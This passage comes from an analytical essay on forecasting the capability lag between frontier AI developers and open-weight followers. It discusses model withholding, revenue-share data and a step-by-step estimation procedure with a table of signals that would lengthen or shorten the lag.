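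When a developer withholds a model, followers also can't train on its outputs and may not learn which abilities it has. In the equation, the borrowed part of a follower's progress then depends on its distance from the best *public* model. Suppose a follower is five months behind, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and the leader stops releasing models but continues its research at the same pace. After about seven months, the follower matches the best public model and appears from public scores to have caught up, but the leader's internal model is seven months ahead. With nothing left to borrow, the follower then falls another half-month behind every month.

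The leader's advantage could grow faster than this if its internal models speed up its research. It could also disappear suddenly if someone stole the weights.

Leaders can't easily withhold models for long, because customers leave. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, halves within twelve weeks, and that newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and the market was growing so fast that a typical model's actual revenue barely fell over its first year. Even so, a company that held back its best model while a rival released one would soon lose customers. Long withholding is more likely if the leading companies all do it or a government requires it.

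### A procedure, with an example

1. Define the gap. Choose the follower, the task, and whether the clock stops at hosted access or at downloadable weights.
2. Start from recent lags on at least two measures, including one that uses private tests.
3. Split the follower's progress into its own and what it borrows. Change only the parts that are likely to change, and check whether other routes would replace one that closes.
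4. Choose a steady and a faster pace for the leader, and convert the lag into a difference in capability for each.
5. If the question concerns the leader's true position, add the time it holds models before release.
6. Write down a range and a date for checking it.

For example, a reasonable central estimate is that someone will publish weights matching Claude Fable 5.2 on the index Raschka uses six months after its release, with a range of three to twelve months. Three recent open-weight models, K3, K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, were 64 to 175 days behind at release, which suggests a lag of two to six months. The chip rule and the delays to GLM-5.5 and K4 suggest a lag near the top of that range or longer. For unfamiliar tasks, where open models have trailed by roughly three months more, the central estimate would be nine months. If Anthropic held Fable 5.2 for nearly four months before release,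 as it apparently held Mythos before releasing Fable 5, the lag on the index would be about ten months from the end of training.

Several observations should move such an estimate:

| Observation | Effect on the expected lag |
|---|---|
| Moonshot or Z.ai loses its overseas compute entirely | Longer |
| Several leading developers block distillation at the same time | Longer |
| Leaders' models improve faster, and followers' do not | Longer |
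| Leaders keep their best models internal | Longer in truth, shorter on public tests |
| A follower matches a leader on new private tests | Shorter |
| A leader's weights or training methods leak | Shorter, perhaps at once |
| Chinese developers pool their compute | Shorter |
| Leaders slow down | Shorter if followers rely mainly on their own work, otherwise little change |

GLM-5.5 and K4 will be the most informative releases of early and mid-2027. If they arrive late but close to the frontier, a chip shortage is the likely cause, and the lag should shrink again if Chinese developers get more chips. If they arrive on their revised schedules but do much worse than expected on private tests, the loss of access to American models' outputs becomes a more plausible explanation, and estimates of how much followers borrow should go up.
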